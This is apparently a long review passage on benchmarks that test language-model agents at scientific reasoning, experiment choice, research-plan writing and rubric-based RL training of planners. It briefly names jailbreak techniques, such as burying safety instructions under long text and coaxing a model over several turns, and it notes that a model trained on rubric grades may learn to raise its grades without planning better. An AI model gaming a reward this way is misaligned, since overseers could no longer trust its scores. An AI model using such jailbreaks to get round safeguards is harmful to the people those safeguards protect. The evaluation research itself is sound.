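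Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, recount that 6 of Wason's 29 participants named the correct rule at their first announcement and 21 eventually did. They gave eleven language models a similar game with more varied rules. Success ranged from 6% for a small Qwen3 model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often tested triples that didn't fit their current guess tended to succeed more often.

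To see whether changing the habit of running confirming tests would help, Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions from psychology, one to reverse some property of the last triple and one to look for two complementary rules at once. For the six models that reason at length before answering, the instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. For the other five, the first instruction raised the average from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. Confirming tests are only part of the problem. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success from 33% to 41% even though it then tested against its own guess less often.

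*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. A model might see three vertebrates when the hidden category is "animal". If its first guess is "vertebrate", it has to test something outside that guess, such as an insect, to find that the category is broader. The best of twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the category in 75% of games and expected only 27% of its tests to fit its guess. For the models without extended reasoning, that share was between 66% and 82%, and the best of them found the category in 41% of games.

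Seeking confirmation can be useful. Bertolazzi and colleagues point out that when a guess is broader than the true rule, an example that fits the guess can refute it. If someone believes the category is "animal" and it is really "vertebrate", proposing an insect would show that the guess is wrong. Both games mostly use rules broader than the obvious first guess, so they reward tests outside it, but a research agent doesn't know in advance which way its hypothesis is wrong.

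### A missing hypothesis or a badly chosen experiment

Results from the newer test worlds suggest that the strongest agents fail most often at producing the right hypothesis, and less often at collecting the data to support it. Earlier tests could not separate these two kinds of failure well.

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closest to applying Lindley's measure directly. It has ten small simulated worlds, including models of animal growth, the spread of a disease, and how people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. An agent ran up to ten experiments in each. Because the simulator contains the true model, *BoxingGym* could estimate the information gain of each chosen experiment and compare it with that of the best of 100 random experiments. Of the six models tested, all now old, GPT-4o came closest to that standard. Qwen-32B fell further short but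 still predicted well in some worlds, so good predictions are only weak evidence that an agent chose good experiments.

Background knowledge often failed to help. Models told what a world was about sometimes did worse after ten experiments than models given only unlabelled numbers. One model assumed that a signal faded symmetrically around the origin and kept that assumption as results came in. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which describes a newer system for Bayesian experiment design, leaves out two of the ten worlds because a language model plays the human participants in them.

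DiscoveryWorld (2024) covers much more of the scientific process. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a virtual laboratory in which agents use simulated instruments to explore biology, chemistry and physics. It allows up to 1,000 actions per task and scores agents on task completion and their reports. Failures are hard to interpret because the tasks are so broad. An agent may have lacked the right hypothesis, run the wrong experiment or mishandled an instrument.

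*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates two of these by controlling what the agent receives. In one version of each task, the agent gets a formula containing two candidate laws and has to find out which is true. In the other, it gets no candidates. *SciGame* also varies whether the agent chooses its own measurements or receives a preset batch. Some of the laws come from papers published in 2026, and each has an altered version that no agent could have memorised.

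When given the two candidate hypotheses, GPT-6 Astra solved over 95% of the tasks from recent papers after one experiment of its own choosing. Without candidates, it solved 31% of the altered laws after choosing eight experiments, compared with 65% when given eight preset measurements. This comparison disadvantages agents that choose their own experiments, because it counts only the tasks they have finished by the eighth experiment. With no such limit, and a stricter standard that requires the exact equation, GPT-6 Astra solved 17% of the altered laws when it chose its own experiments and 10% when given four preset measurements. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra solved 1% when it chose its own experiments and 8% with the preset measurements.

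The worlds have no measurement noise, so one well-chosen measurement can decide between two laws, though real comparisons are usually noisier. Even so, GPT-6 Astra had little trouble choosing an experiment once it knew the alternatives.

*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about missing hypotheses. It tests agents on simulated systems, such as an ecology in which two populations depend on resources that no instrument measures. An agent chooses experiments within a fixed budget and writes equations for the system, including any hidden quantities. A separate program estimates the numbers in those equations. The completed equations must then predict the results of experiments the agent never saw, such as much longer runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and none of the other seven models solved more than 24.

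For each of the 490 failed attempts, Ji and colleagues fitted the constants in the correct equations to the data the agent had collected. The fitted equations passed the hidden tests in 268 cases (55%). In another 180 they passed only if the fitting started from the true values, and in 42 the data were not good enough. Ji and colleagues also swapped data between agents in worlds that GPT-6 Astra had solved. GPT-6 Astra's equations passed with other agents' data in 193 of 210 cases, but the other agents' equations passed with its data in only 11 of 197.

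This is strong evidence that the agents lacked the right equations, but the benchmark also makes choosing experiments fairly easy. Each budget is at least two and a half times what the least demanding sufficient set of experiments found by Ji and colleagues would use. When they tried randomly chosen experiments on 40 of the worlds, those were sufficient in 27. An agent that could run only one month-long experiment would need to choose far better.

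A model could include the right components and still fail. In 18 worlds with hidden quantities, 69 of 162 final models included the correct number of them, but only eight of those 69 solved the world. In a network of twelve connected parts, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek both found all sixteen connections. GPT-6 Astra modeled the relationships as curves that level off and passed, while DeepSeek modeled them as straight lines and failed badly. Similarly, a hypothesis such as "distracting text is involved" may be too vague to predict what happens when the amount of distracting text doubles.

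Lorup's puzzles show when choosing experiments is harder than analyzing the results. Lorup ran every allowed experiment in a fixed order and gave the results to a program with an ideal method of analysis. This solved at least 98% of the puzzles about telling chemical mechanisms apart, so those puzzles required almost no skill in choosing experiments. It solved between 2% and 28% of the puzzles about finding a hidden rule for number triples, because useful tests in those puzzles depend on earlier answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 43% of the rule puzzles it completed, compared with 93% across the basic puzzles. The rule puzzles also have a very large set of possible rules, so even this result does not completely isolate the skill of choosing experiments.

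### Reading too much into a result

After an experiment, an agent has to decide how much to revise its beliefs. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this step by giving a model both the hypothesis and the evidence. The model reads a biological claim, for example that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. It then receives up to 16 published results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Other claims concern genes that cancer cells need to survive and genetic variants linked to human traits.

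Half of the claims are true, so a forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not significantly beat that score, even though they would rate a true claim above a false one about three times in four. They had useful knowledge but struggled to turn it into sensible probabilities.

All the models also tended to change their probabilities too much when they saw the results one at a time. Igoe and colleagues measured this by comparing how far each model's probabilities moved with how far they should have moved, given how often the claims proved true. The worst, a Qwen3 model answering without reasoning, made updates about eight times too large. After reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate probabilities, a version of the same model made updates close to the right size.

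An agent that overreacts to evidence can also choose its next experiment badly. If one weak result convinces it that length is responsible, it will see little to gain from testing whether distraction is the cause.

Igoe and colleagues then let the models choose which of 16 experiments to see first. They measured the gain in bits, averaged over the three areas of biology:

| How the experiment was chosen | Information gained |
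|---|---|
| At random | 0.023 bits |
| By asking a language model, best result | 0.062 bits |
| By computing expected information gain with trained models | 0.155 bits |

For each candidate experiment, the computed method uses a trained model to estimate the chance that the result will support the hypothesis the experiment directly tests. A second model writes one plausible supportive result and one plausible unsupportive result. The first model then re-estimates the probability of the main claim given each result, and a program picks the experiment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about that claim. When Igoe and colleagues asked the trained model directly which experiment to run, it chose no better than the untrained models. Better probabilities improved the choice only when a program used them to calculate it.

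The size of the advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Igoe and colleagues measured all the gains with a trained model from the same family that supplied the computed method's beliefs, which may favour that method. On the cancer-drug data, the best computed and prompted choices were statistically tied. The computed method was only slightly ahead of asking Claude Opus 5 when measured by how quickly belief in the correct answer rose. In these tests, every experiment cost the same and the models never had to come up with a hypothesis.

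Agents in *Unsatz* had to revise their own hypotheses, and often made them worse. Of the 510 attempts with more than one submission, 235 ended with equations that predicted less accurately than an earlier version. In one ecology world, DeepSeek's revision cut the error on data it had already collected by 76%, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126, because the new equations let a population grow without limit under conditions the agent had not tried. One more experiment outside the range it had tried might have exposed this, but the agent's only score measured how well its equations fit the data it already had.

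### Designs that need more than one comparison

Many of these worlds provide a list of experiments to choose from, but a social scientist studying a collection of texts has to decide what to measure and what else could explain the pattern. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini et al., 2026) presents a system for this kind of work. One agent proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, and another chooses the measurements and control variables, runs the statistical test and sends back its analysis. The first agent then refines or drops the hypothesis.

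An earlier method had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker in speeches from the US Congress. The new system hypothesized that this result depended on the session. Members of the majority party say the phrase more often, whichever party that is, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When the system controlled for the session, the phrase was no longer a useful predictor, and in sessions with a Democratic majority the pattern reversed. The system had no reason to run this test until it had considered another explanation for the original result.

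Feedback from experiments also produced more hypotheses that survived testing. On news headlines, the full system found 18 statistically significant hypotheses, while a version that generated all its hypotheses at once, with the same number of calls to the model, found 10. This fits Klahr and Dunbar's observation that some hypotheses come only from looking at results.

Sengupta and colleagues tested the design step separately. They took 20 hypotheses from published studies and had an expert sort them by how difficult a test each one required. Different models then designed and ran the tests.

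| Model | Single feature, direct test | Control variables needed | Several steps or interacting causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 30% | 10% | 10% |

Every model did worse when the design required more than a direct test. GPT-4o beat Qwen3-32B (with reasoning) on the easy designs but lost to it on the others, so a benchmark of simple experiments could rank agents in the wrong order.

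The models tested are well behind current ones, and with 20 hypotheses divided among three levels, each percentage is based on only a handful. The hypotheses also came from published findings, so a high score shows that a model can reproduce a known result, but not that it would reject a plausible but false hypothesis.

### What simplified worlds leave out

Test worlds usually guarantee that the answer exists and that the agent can reach it. In *Unsatz*, the agent writes its equations in the same small language that generated the world, so it can always express the truth. Lorup discards puzzles that the permitted experiments cannot settle. Other researchers have found such puzzles in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), where agents have a fixed number of rounds to find the force law of a simulated world. Failure in those cases is not evidence about the agent's ability. In real research, an agent also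 has to recognise when the available experiments cannot answer the question.

Closed worlds also settle some decisions before the agent starts. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) added two more searches to the original account, one for ways of representing data and one for kinds of experiment. A closed world usually supplies most of the representations and kinds of experiment. For the long-document team, the hardest step may have been realising that it could build four versions of the same document, and an agent that picked "add neutral filler" from a menu would have skipped that step.

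Some newer benchmarks use material from real science. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) has six campaigns built from published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. Agents choose batches of designs to measure within a budget, then deliver a model that ranks designs they have not seen. Some agents found promising designs but could not predict which other designs would work, while others ranked unseen designs well but had measured too few good ones. An agent needs both abilities to pass, so a failing result alone would not show which one it lacked.

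An agent can also predict well while its explanation is wrong. GPT-6 Astra passed one of the ecology worlds in *Unsatz* even though its equations were wrong about which population uses up which resource. *EurekaBench* (2026) scores prediction and scientific insight separately on problems from several sciences, including a problem on the flow of ice shelves. The agents it tested predicted more accurately than human scientists but were much worse at drawing insights from the mechanisms they proposed.

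## Tests that grade written research plans

The designers of a simulated world can score an agent because they know the answer. Nobody knows the answer to a real research question until someone does the study, so testers grade research plans against finished studies. They give a model the idea behind a published paper, hide the rest, and compare the model's plan with what the researchers did.

### From a finished paper to a grade

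In October 2025 Huang and colleagues built such a test from 200 papers that ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, had chosen as highlights of its 2025 programme. It works in five steps:

1. The testers drop any paper with a public preprint from before October 2024, when GPT-5's training data ends, so that the models are unlikely to have read it.
2. A language model, o4-mini, rewrites the paper's abstract as a short research idea, leaving out the results and the names of new methods.
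3. The same model reads the full paper, extracts the research plan behind it, and turns that plan into a rubric of yes-or-no questions. The rubric has five sections: introduction, key literature, methods, experimental design, and resources and ethics.
4. The tested model sees the idea and the section headings, and writes its own plan.
5. o4-mini grades the plan one section at a time. It answers yes only where the plan explicitly meets the criterion.

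One example comes from a paper on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer questions it has learned to refuse. The idea is to make models refuse harmless questions with known answers, jailbreak them, and measure how much worse their answers become. GPT-5's plan got a yes for proposing to train the refusals into a model, but a no for not proposing to analyse how the loss of accuracy depends on task difficulty.

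A section's score is the share of its questions answered yes. The paper's score is the average of its five section scores, weighted equally, and the final figure is the mean over all 200 papers, with three plans per idea. Because sections are weighted equally, each question counts for more in a section with fewer questions. The jailbreak rubric has 14 questions on methods and seven on resources and ethics, so mentioning data licences adds twice as much to the score as defining the baseline against which to measure the damage.

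### Where GPT-5 lost marks

Given a one-line instruction and the section headings, GPT-5 scored 62.0%, o4-mini 45.7% and GPT-4.1 34.9%. Huang and colleagues also tried a longer prompt with a worked example, and an agent that could search for papers.

| GPT-5, October 2025 | One-line prompt | Instructions and example | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 60.9% | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Key literature | 47.7% | 44.2% | 48.1% |
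| Methods | 70.9% | 70.2% | 68.4% |
| Experimental design | 56.7% | 57.4% | 55.7% |
| Resources and ethics | 73.8% | 81.0% | 75.9% |
| Average | 62.0% | 63.2% | 61.9% |

Literature was the weakest section for nearly every model. The longer prompt raised GPT-5's average only because it improved the section on resources and ethics. The average over the other four sections fell slightly. Choosing the best of GPT-5's three plans for each paper would have made a bigger difference than the longer prompt did, giving 68.1%, but a planner without the rubric can't be sure which plan is best.

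Huang and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4.1's planning by fine-tuning it on 2,000 pairs of ideas and plans from ICML 2024 papers, but its score fell from 40.8% to 31.6%. Most of the loss was in the resources and ethics section, where its score dropped from 65% to 22%. Papers often leave out practical details such as computing time, and the model learned to leave them out too. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-4.1's score on the other sections by 0.7 points and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's by 3.7. Both models improved a little on methods but got worse at experimental design and invented more references. One possible reason for the invented references is that the example plans cite papers that were not in the models' original training data, which may have taught them to cite papers they had no knowledge of.

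### Choosing experiments and choosing materials

SCOPE, a benchmark from August 2026, starts at a later point in a study. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model gets a finished method, broken into its parts, and a list of related work, and has to design experiments to test the method. The benchmark draws on 300 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, covering 19 research areas. The researchers picked the papers by how popular their code was on GitHub.

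GPT-5.2 marks each plan out of five on six dimensions: the main experiments, ablations, further analyses, datasets, baselines (existing methods to compare against) and metrics. A plan gets zero on a dimension if it includes a made-up dataset or baseline, uses a metric that doesn't suit the task, or breaks a stated constraint.

The average total score was 14.81 out of 30. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest with 18.62, followed by GPT-5.2 with 18.22, and Grok-4 scored lowest with 12.55. Choosing experiments and choosing materials were worth 15 points each, and every model scored higher on experiments, by an average of 2.78 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.62 for its analyses and 2.01 for its datasets.

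Liu, Wu and colleagues conclude that choosing materials is the core bottleneck, but their marking scheme makes that hard to establish. The judge ignores which datasets a plan names when it marks the choice of experiments, and a plan can earn full marks there by improving on the paper. When the judge marks datasets, however, a plan that misses all of the paper's most-used ones gets at most one point out of five, even if its alternatives are reasonable. A model that made sound but different choices would therefore show the same gap between the two marks. Some of the weakness is real, since in about 13% of cases Kimi-K2 made an error that brings an automatic zero. Experts would have to judge the substitute datasets without knowing what the paper used to find out how much of the weakness is real.

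### Why search added so little

Researchers normally read before planning, so access to papers ought to help. Huang and colleagues let the agent in their test run five searches and read summaries of five papers. They blocked the target paper, everything that cites it, and anything published after the conference deadline, because in trial runs a search engine could find the target paper from the idea alone.

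They report that the agent did no better than plain prompting, but search beat the best prompt for three of the eight models. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 40.8% to 47.4%, with gains in every section. Search seems to have helped some models that had less knowledge to begin with, while GPT-5 gained nothing overall.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to searches that returned loosely related papers, which then displaced better knowledge. In one case, GPT-5 without search correctly named a founding article on using predictions to guide policy, but with search it instead cited the more technical papers that the tool had found. To test this explanation, they gave the models up to three "carefully curated" papers, which a language model had selected using the target paper's own introduction and reference list. GPT-4.1 gained 3.5 points and GPT-5 gained 0.2, while GPT-5's literature score fell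 by 3.9. The strongest model barely improved even with help that required access to the finished paper, so poor search results can't be the whole explanation.

In SCOPE, GPT-5.2's score fell from 18.22 to 16.77 with search. It lost about two points on choosing experiments and gained half a point on choosing materials. Five of the seven models showed no significant change in their totals. Liu, Wu and colleagues think that choosing materials and designing experiments in the same context distracts the model, so they created a workflow called OptED to separate the two. An agent first searches for datasets and baselines and selects a set, then designs experiments using that set, and finally assembles the plan. In the first two stages, it works in small steps, such as adding one dataset and recording the reason, and sees the result of each step before taking the next. Written norms and a checklist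 guide its choices.

| Score out of 30, August 2026 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.22 | 13.92 | 13.05 |
| Search | 16.77 | 13.76 | 12.88 |
| Search, with separate stages | 18.51 | 14.95 | 13.73 |
| Separate stages and small steps | 20.31 | 17.28 | 14.46 |
| Full OptED, with norms and checklist | 20.47 | 17.98 | 14.86 |

Using separate stages was enough to reverse the drop in GPT-5.2's score caused by search, and working in small steps added a further gain of about the same size. The norms partly repeat the marking scheme, since both call for ablations that change one thing at a time. This could have inflated the scores, but the norms contributed little. Extra computation is a more serious concern, because OptED allows up to 70 steps in its first stage and 50 in its second, and the simpler methods did not get the same budget.

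### Designing ablations

Ablations make a good narrow test of experimental design because a description of a method already names the parts a researcher might remove. In July 2025, *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tested models on two such tasks, and a later version of the paper added GPT-5.4 to the models tested. In one, a model reads each of 83 papers through the methods section and proposes ablations, which a panel of three model judges compares with those the researchers ran. In the other, the model reads a full submission to ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and tries to identify the missing ablations that reviewers asked for.

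The best system found an average of 45% of the expected ablations across the two tasks. On ten papers from the first task, people had an F1 score of 0.65 and the best model had 0.42. F1 combines the share of proposed ablations that match the paper's with the share of the paper's ablations that the planner found.

Grading proposals against one paper could penalise good ideas that its authors never had. To test this, Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 ablations proposed by GPT-5.4. Of these, 58 matched an ablation in the paper, seven were valuable additions, and 40 were neither. Counting the additions would raise the useful share from 55% to 62%, so for ablations, grading against a single paper misses few good ideas. A whole research plan leaves far more room for sound alternatives, so the same check could give a different result.

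*AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, July 2025) uses expert marks instead of matching. Its 1,500 tasks come from 807 papers on language processing. Each task gives the main experiment, its results and the part of the method that the ablation should test. Experts mark the proposed ablation out of five before they see the one in the paper. DeepSeek-R1-0528 did best of the 18 models, with 4.11. On a small sample, two human experts who had not seen the original designs averaged 4.80, about the same as the papers' own ablations at 4.77.

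Many models chose worthwhile things to test but contradicted the setup they had been given. o4-mini, for example, scored 4.23 for importance and 3.78 for consistency with the research context. When experts wrote up to 50 words of criticism on a sample of failed designs, GPT-4o repaired the faults well enough to raise its average soundness score from 2.0 to 4.6.

### Recognising a flawed plan

An agent working alone has to find such faults itself. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., May 2026) tested whether models can judge a plan before anyone runs it. It used 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions, with the results removed, and included only papers whose reviewers had largely agreed on how sound the work was. Based on the reviewers' soundness scores, 641 proposals counted as strong and 458 as weak. Twelve models had to classify each proposal as strong or weak.

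With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 74% of the weak proposals. When a strict prompt told them to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the weak ones but also rejected most of the strong ones. The last column below shows what this would mean for an agent that pursued only the proposals the model approved.

| Filter | Weak proposals approved | Strong proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are weak |
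|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 74% | 92% | 37% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 35% | 75% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 28% | 66% | 23% |

The average model with an ordinary prompt barely works as a filter. The better models remove a useful share of the weak proposals, but the right prompt varies by model. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal in the set.

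GPT-5.4 catches gross errors in proposals but misses many subtler ones. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiments into 100 strong proposals, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Even an evaluator that retrieves related papers still approved about 66% of the weak proposals at its most balanced setting.

The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, so disappointing results may have lowered their scores for soundness. To check this, Ho and colleagues had twelve machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals, using the same hypotheses and experimental plans that the models saw. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish how well people can do the task.

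### People and models as graders

Most of these tests use models as judges, and how closely the judges agree with people depends on what they have to decide. Huang and colleagues graded ten plans by hand, two for each of five papers, and compared their answers with those of several models. o4-mini reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.49 for random answers. In *AbGen*, where judges gave marks out of five, the best of 14 models had an overall correlation of only 0.31 with the experts. GPT-4.1-mini's average overall marks for the systems ranged from 4.65 to 4.96, while the experts' averages ranged from 3.28 to 4.11.

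A yes-or-no question is easier for the judge, who only has to check whether the plan includes a particular item. But the judge doesn't grade the quality of that item, so a plan that includes a control experiment gets a yes even if the control wouldn't work.

Liu, Wu and colleagues tried to get reliable marks out of five by writing detailed descriptions of each score. On 60 plans, agreement between GPT-5.2 and a human expert was between 0.73 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team had revised the rubric and the prompt until agreement was high enough, so these figures probably overstate how well GPT-5.2 would agree with a new expert on new plans.

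The clearest comparison of human and model graders comes from outside machine learning. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (July 2026), Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues used eight projects conceived by experts, on topics such as gravitational waves and galaxy alignment. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers and two newer models then graded all 32 plans without being told who had written them.

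| Average mark out of five | Plans by people | Plans by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The human reviewers saw no overall difference, although they preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects. The AI reviewers preferred the AI plans in all eight. It seems more likely that the AI reviewers favored the style of the AI plans than that the people undervalued those plans, though the second explanation remains possible because nobody carried out the projects. The gap between the AI reviewers' scores for AI and human plans was much larger for clarity and for listing resources than for the suitability of the methods, and both AI reviewers correctly identified which of the 32 plans came from people. The gap remained when the model scored the plans before guessing their origin.

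Equal marks from human reviewers are weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem, because the plans were short and the people who wrote them put in very different amounts of effort. One human plan, on gravitational waves, scored only 2.4. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the quality of the human plan and the AI plans' advantage, which they interpret as showing that the AI did best where the human plan was thin. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because the advantage is the AI score minus the human score, so a lower human score automatically increases it.

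These results matter for SCOPE, where GPT-5.2 graded its own plans as well as other models' plans. The physics study is somewhat reassuring, since it found no sign that AI reviewers favour plans from their own company's models. But if someone added human plans to SCOPE or Idea2Plan, a model judge might well mark them down for their style.

### What the scores can support

Neither benchmark has a human baseline, so we cannot tell whether GPT-5's 62% is poor or excellent. A good researcher who had not read the paper might score 50% or 80% on the same rubric.

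| Test | Date | Best result for a model | People on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AbGen* | July 2025 | 4.11 out of 5 | 4.80 |
| *AblationBench* | July 2025, later revised | F1 of 0.42 on ten papers | 0.65 |
| Idea2Plan | October 2025 | 63.2% | Not tested |
| *SoundnessBench* | May 2026, later revised | GPT-5.4 rejected 65% of weak proposals and approved 75% of strong ones | No reliable figure |
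| Physics study | July 2026, with plans from mid-2025 | 3.74 out of 5 (DeepSeek) | 3.52 |
| SCOPE | August 2026 | 18.62 out of 30, or 20.47 with OptED | Not tested |

None of these scores comes from the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so they are weak evidence of what the best agents can do in late 2026. Rerunning Idea2Plan on newer models might not be a fair test, because a model trained after the summer of 2025 may have seen its 200 papers. The benchmark needs new papers for each generation of models. SCOPE already has this problem. It instructs models not to draw on anything published after the original paper, but a model can't set aside its training, and papers with popular code are the most likely to be in its training data. Memorisation would make high scores less impressive, but low scores would still be evidence of a real weakness. Memorisation seems to make little difference to how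 well models judge proposals. Ho and colleagues found a false-approval rate of 77% on 2026 submissions, using models whose training data ended too early to include them, compared with 74% on the full set.

Basing a rubric on one paper causes problems even when no model has seen the paper. The idea in the jailbreak example calls for "representative jailbreak strategies". The rubric has separate questions on seven kinds, including genetic algorithms, because the original researchers used those seven. GPT-5 proposed two others, burying the safety instructions under a long text and coaxing the model over several turns, and the rubric has no question about either. Huang and colleagues anticipated this problem and told the model that wrote the rubrics to ask only for what any sound plan would need, and to accept similar work in place of a particular citation. Eight experts, each looking at one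 paper, gave the resulting questions an average rating of at least 4.0 out of 5 in every section, but the jailbreak rubric still includes choices specific to the original paper.

A finished paper also contains things its authors learned along the way, so a rubric drawn from it grades a first plan against a revised one. Suppose the long-document team discovers that filler from legal texts lowers accuracy and filler from novels does not, and publishes a comparison of the two. A plan graded with a rubric drawn from that paper would lose marks for leaving out a comparison that the team itself had not originally planned. Revisions of this kind are common. Abramovich and Chechik sampled 50 papers whose reviewers had asked for ablations and found that in 41 cases the authors accepted the suggestions and added the ablations in their replies or later versions.

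Other criteria are too easy because the research idea already gives them away. The jailbreak idea includes proposing a metric for the loss of performance, and one of the rubric questions is whether the plan defines such a metric. When building *PaperGym*, Wang and colleagues measured how often a question gives away its own criteria.

Yes-or-no rubrics also reward coverage. A plan gains a point for every item it includes and loses none for proposing experiments that would waste a month. When Huang and colleagues let GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write longer plans, both models scored higher. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini stayed ahead when all models had to be brief, so Huang and colleagues argue that length does not explain the ranking. Length can still raise the absolute scores, so these rubrics hardly test the choice of what to leave out. That choice was most of the problem for the long-document team, which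 had only two days. *AblationBench* handles this better because its F1 measure penalizes unmatched proposals.

Apart from the physics study, all of these tests draw on AI research. Zhao, Chen and colleagues also tried 27 ablation tasks from biomedicine and computer networking, and GPT-4o scored about as well on them as on language processing. ResearchPlanGen, Goel and colleagues' training dataset, also includes medical papers. But these rubrics mostly omit things that laboratory and field sciences depend on. Huang and colleagues left timelines, logistics and human expertise out of their template because a language model cannot easily determine them. In the physics study, human reviewers gave AI plans their lowest marks in the category of feasibility, timeline and risk, with an average of 3.24 out of five. They complained of round-number schedules and unrealistic timelines, though they gave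 human-written plans only 3.31 in the same category.

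## Experiments in training models to plan research

Once researchers can grade plans automatically, they can also use the grades to train a model. A model judge can grade a plan far faster than a team could carry it out, so the model being trained can train on thousands of research goals. But it may learn to get higher grades without planning any better. Goel and colleagues described the basic method in December 2025 and had human experts compare plans the model wrote before and after training.

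### From a published paper to a reward

For machine learning, Goel and colleagues collected 6,872 training goals, each from a different conference paper. Their ResearchPlanGen dataset also has goals from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects. The method works as follows:

1. A language model, Llama-4-Maverick, reads a paper and picks out up to three insights. For each one, it describes the problem the researchers faced before they had the insight, which becomes the research goal. It also writes 15 rubric items and a reference plan that summarises what the researchers did.
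2. A second model, Claude-4-Sonnet, cuts each rubric to ten items and keeps the best candidate from each paper.
3. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, sees only the goal and writes eight plans for it, each at most 750 words long.
4. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B, which training never changes, grades the plans with the rubric and reference plan in hand. It first lists a plan's weaknesses. Then, for each rubric item, it checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether the plan explains how to do what it proposes and whether a cheaper approach would work as well. An item counts as satisfied only if the plan breaks none of the seven.
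5. A program turns the grades into rewards and updates the model.

A model can usefully grade its own plans this way because checking whether a plan contains a certain control experiment is easier than thinking of the experiment. The reward is

reward = (rubric items satisfied ÷ rubric items in total) − penalty

where the penalty is 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format, and 0 otherwise. The limit is needed because length tends to raise rubric scores, and in early runs without one, plans grew much longer.

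One goal in the test set is to design a system that improves the documentation of software tools for language models. The system has to be fully automated, work for many tools and keep up as the tools change. Five of the ten rubric items cover stated requirements like these, and the other five cover things the goal leaves out, such as learning the tools by trial and error, trying a wide variety of uses, and deciding when to stop by comparing successive versions of the documentation. That stopping rule looks more like one team's solution than something every good plan needs.

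Before training, Qwen3-30B proposed logging how language models used the tools and correcting the documentation where it didn't match. Claude-4-Sonnet graded this plan for comparison and found that it met four of the ten items, all stated requirements. If the frozen copy gave the same grades, the reward would be 4/10 − 0 = 0.4. The trained model's plan added a small model that tries out the tools and records what happens. This plan met the same four items and two of the unstated ones, which would earn 0.6, or −0.4 if the plan broke the length limit.

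The update depends on how the eight plans for a goal compare. Suppose their rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.11, so the best plans get an advantage of (0.6 − 0.45)/0.11 ≈ 1.3, and the plans with a reward of 0.4 get an advantage of about −0.4. Training then makes the model more likely to write the above-average plans and less likely to write the below-average ones. This technique, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), doesn't require anyone to know what a perfect plan would score. But if all eight plans get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that goal.

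Both the rubrics and the general guidelines helped. In trials with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the full method raised the share of rubric items satisfied from 12.0% to 29.7%. The share reached 20.9% when the grader had the guidelines without the rubrics, and 19.8% when the grader ignored the guidelines and checked only whether a plan addressed each rubric item.

### Experts preferred plans that were harder to carry out

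Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the initial and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, and each had 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. They chose a plan before seeing the rubric, so they weren't simply counting its items.

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
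|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

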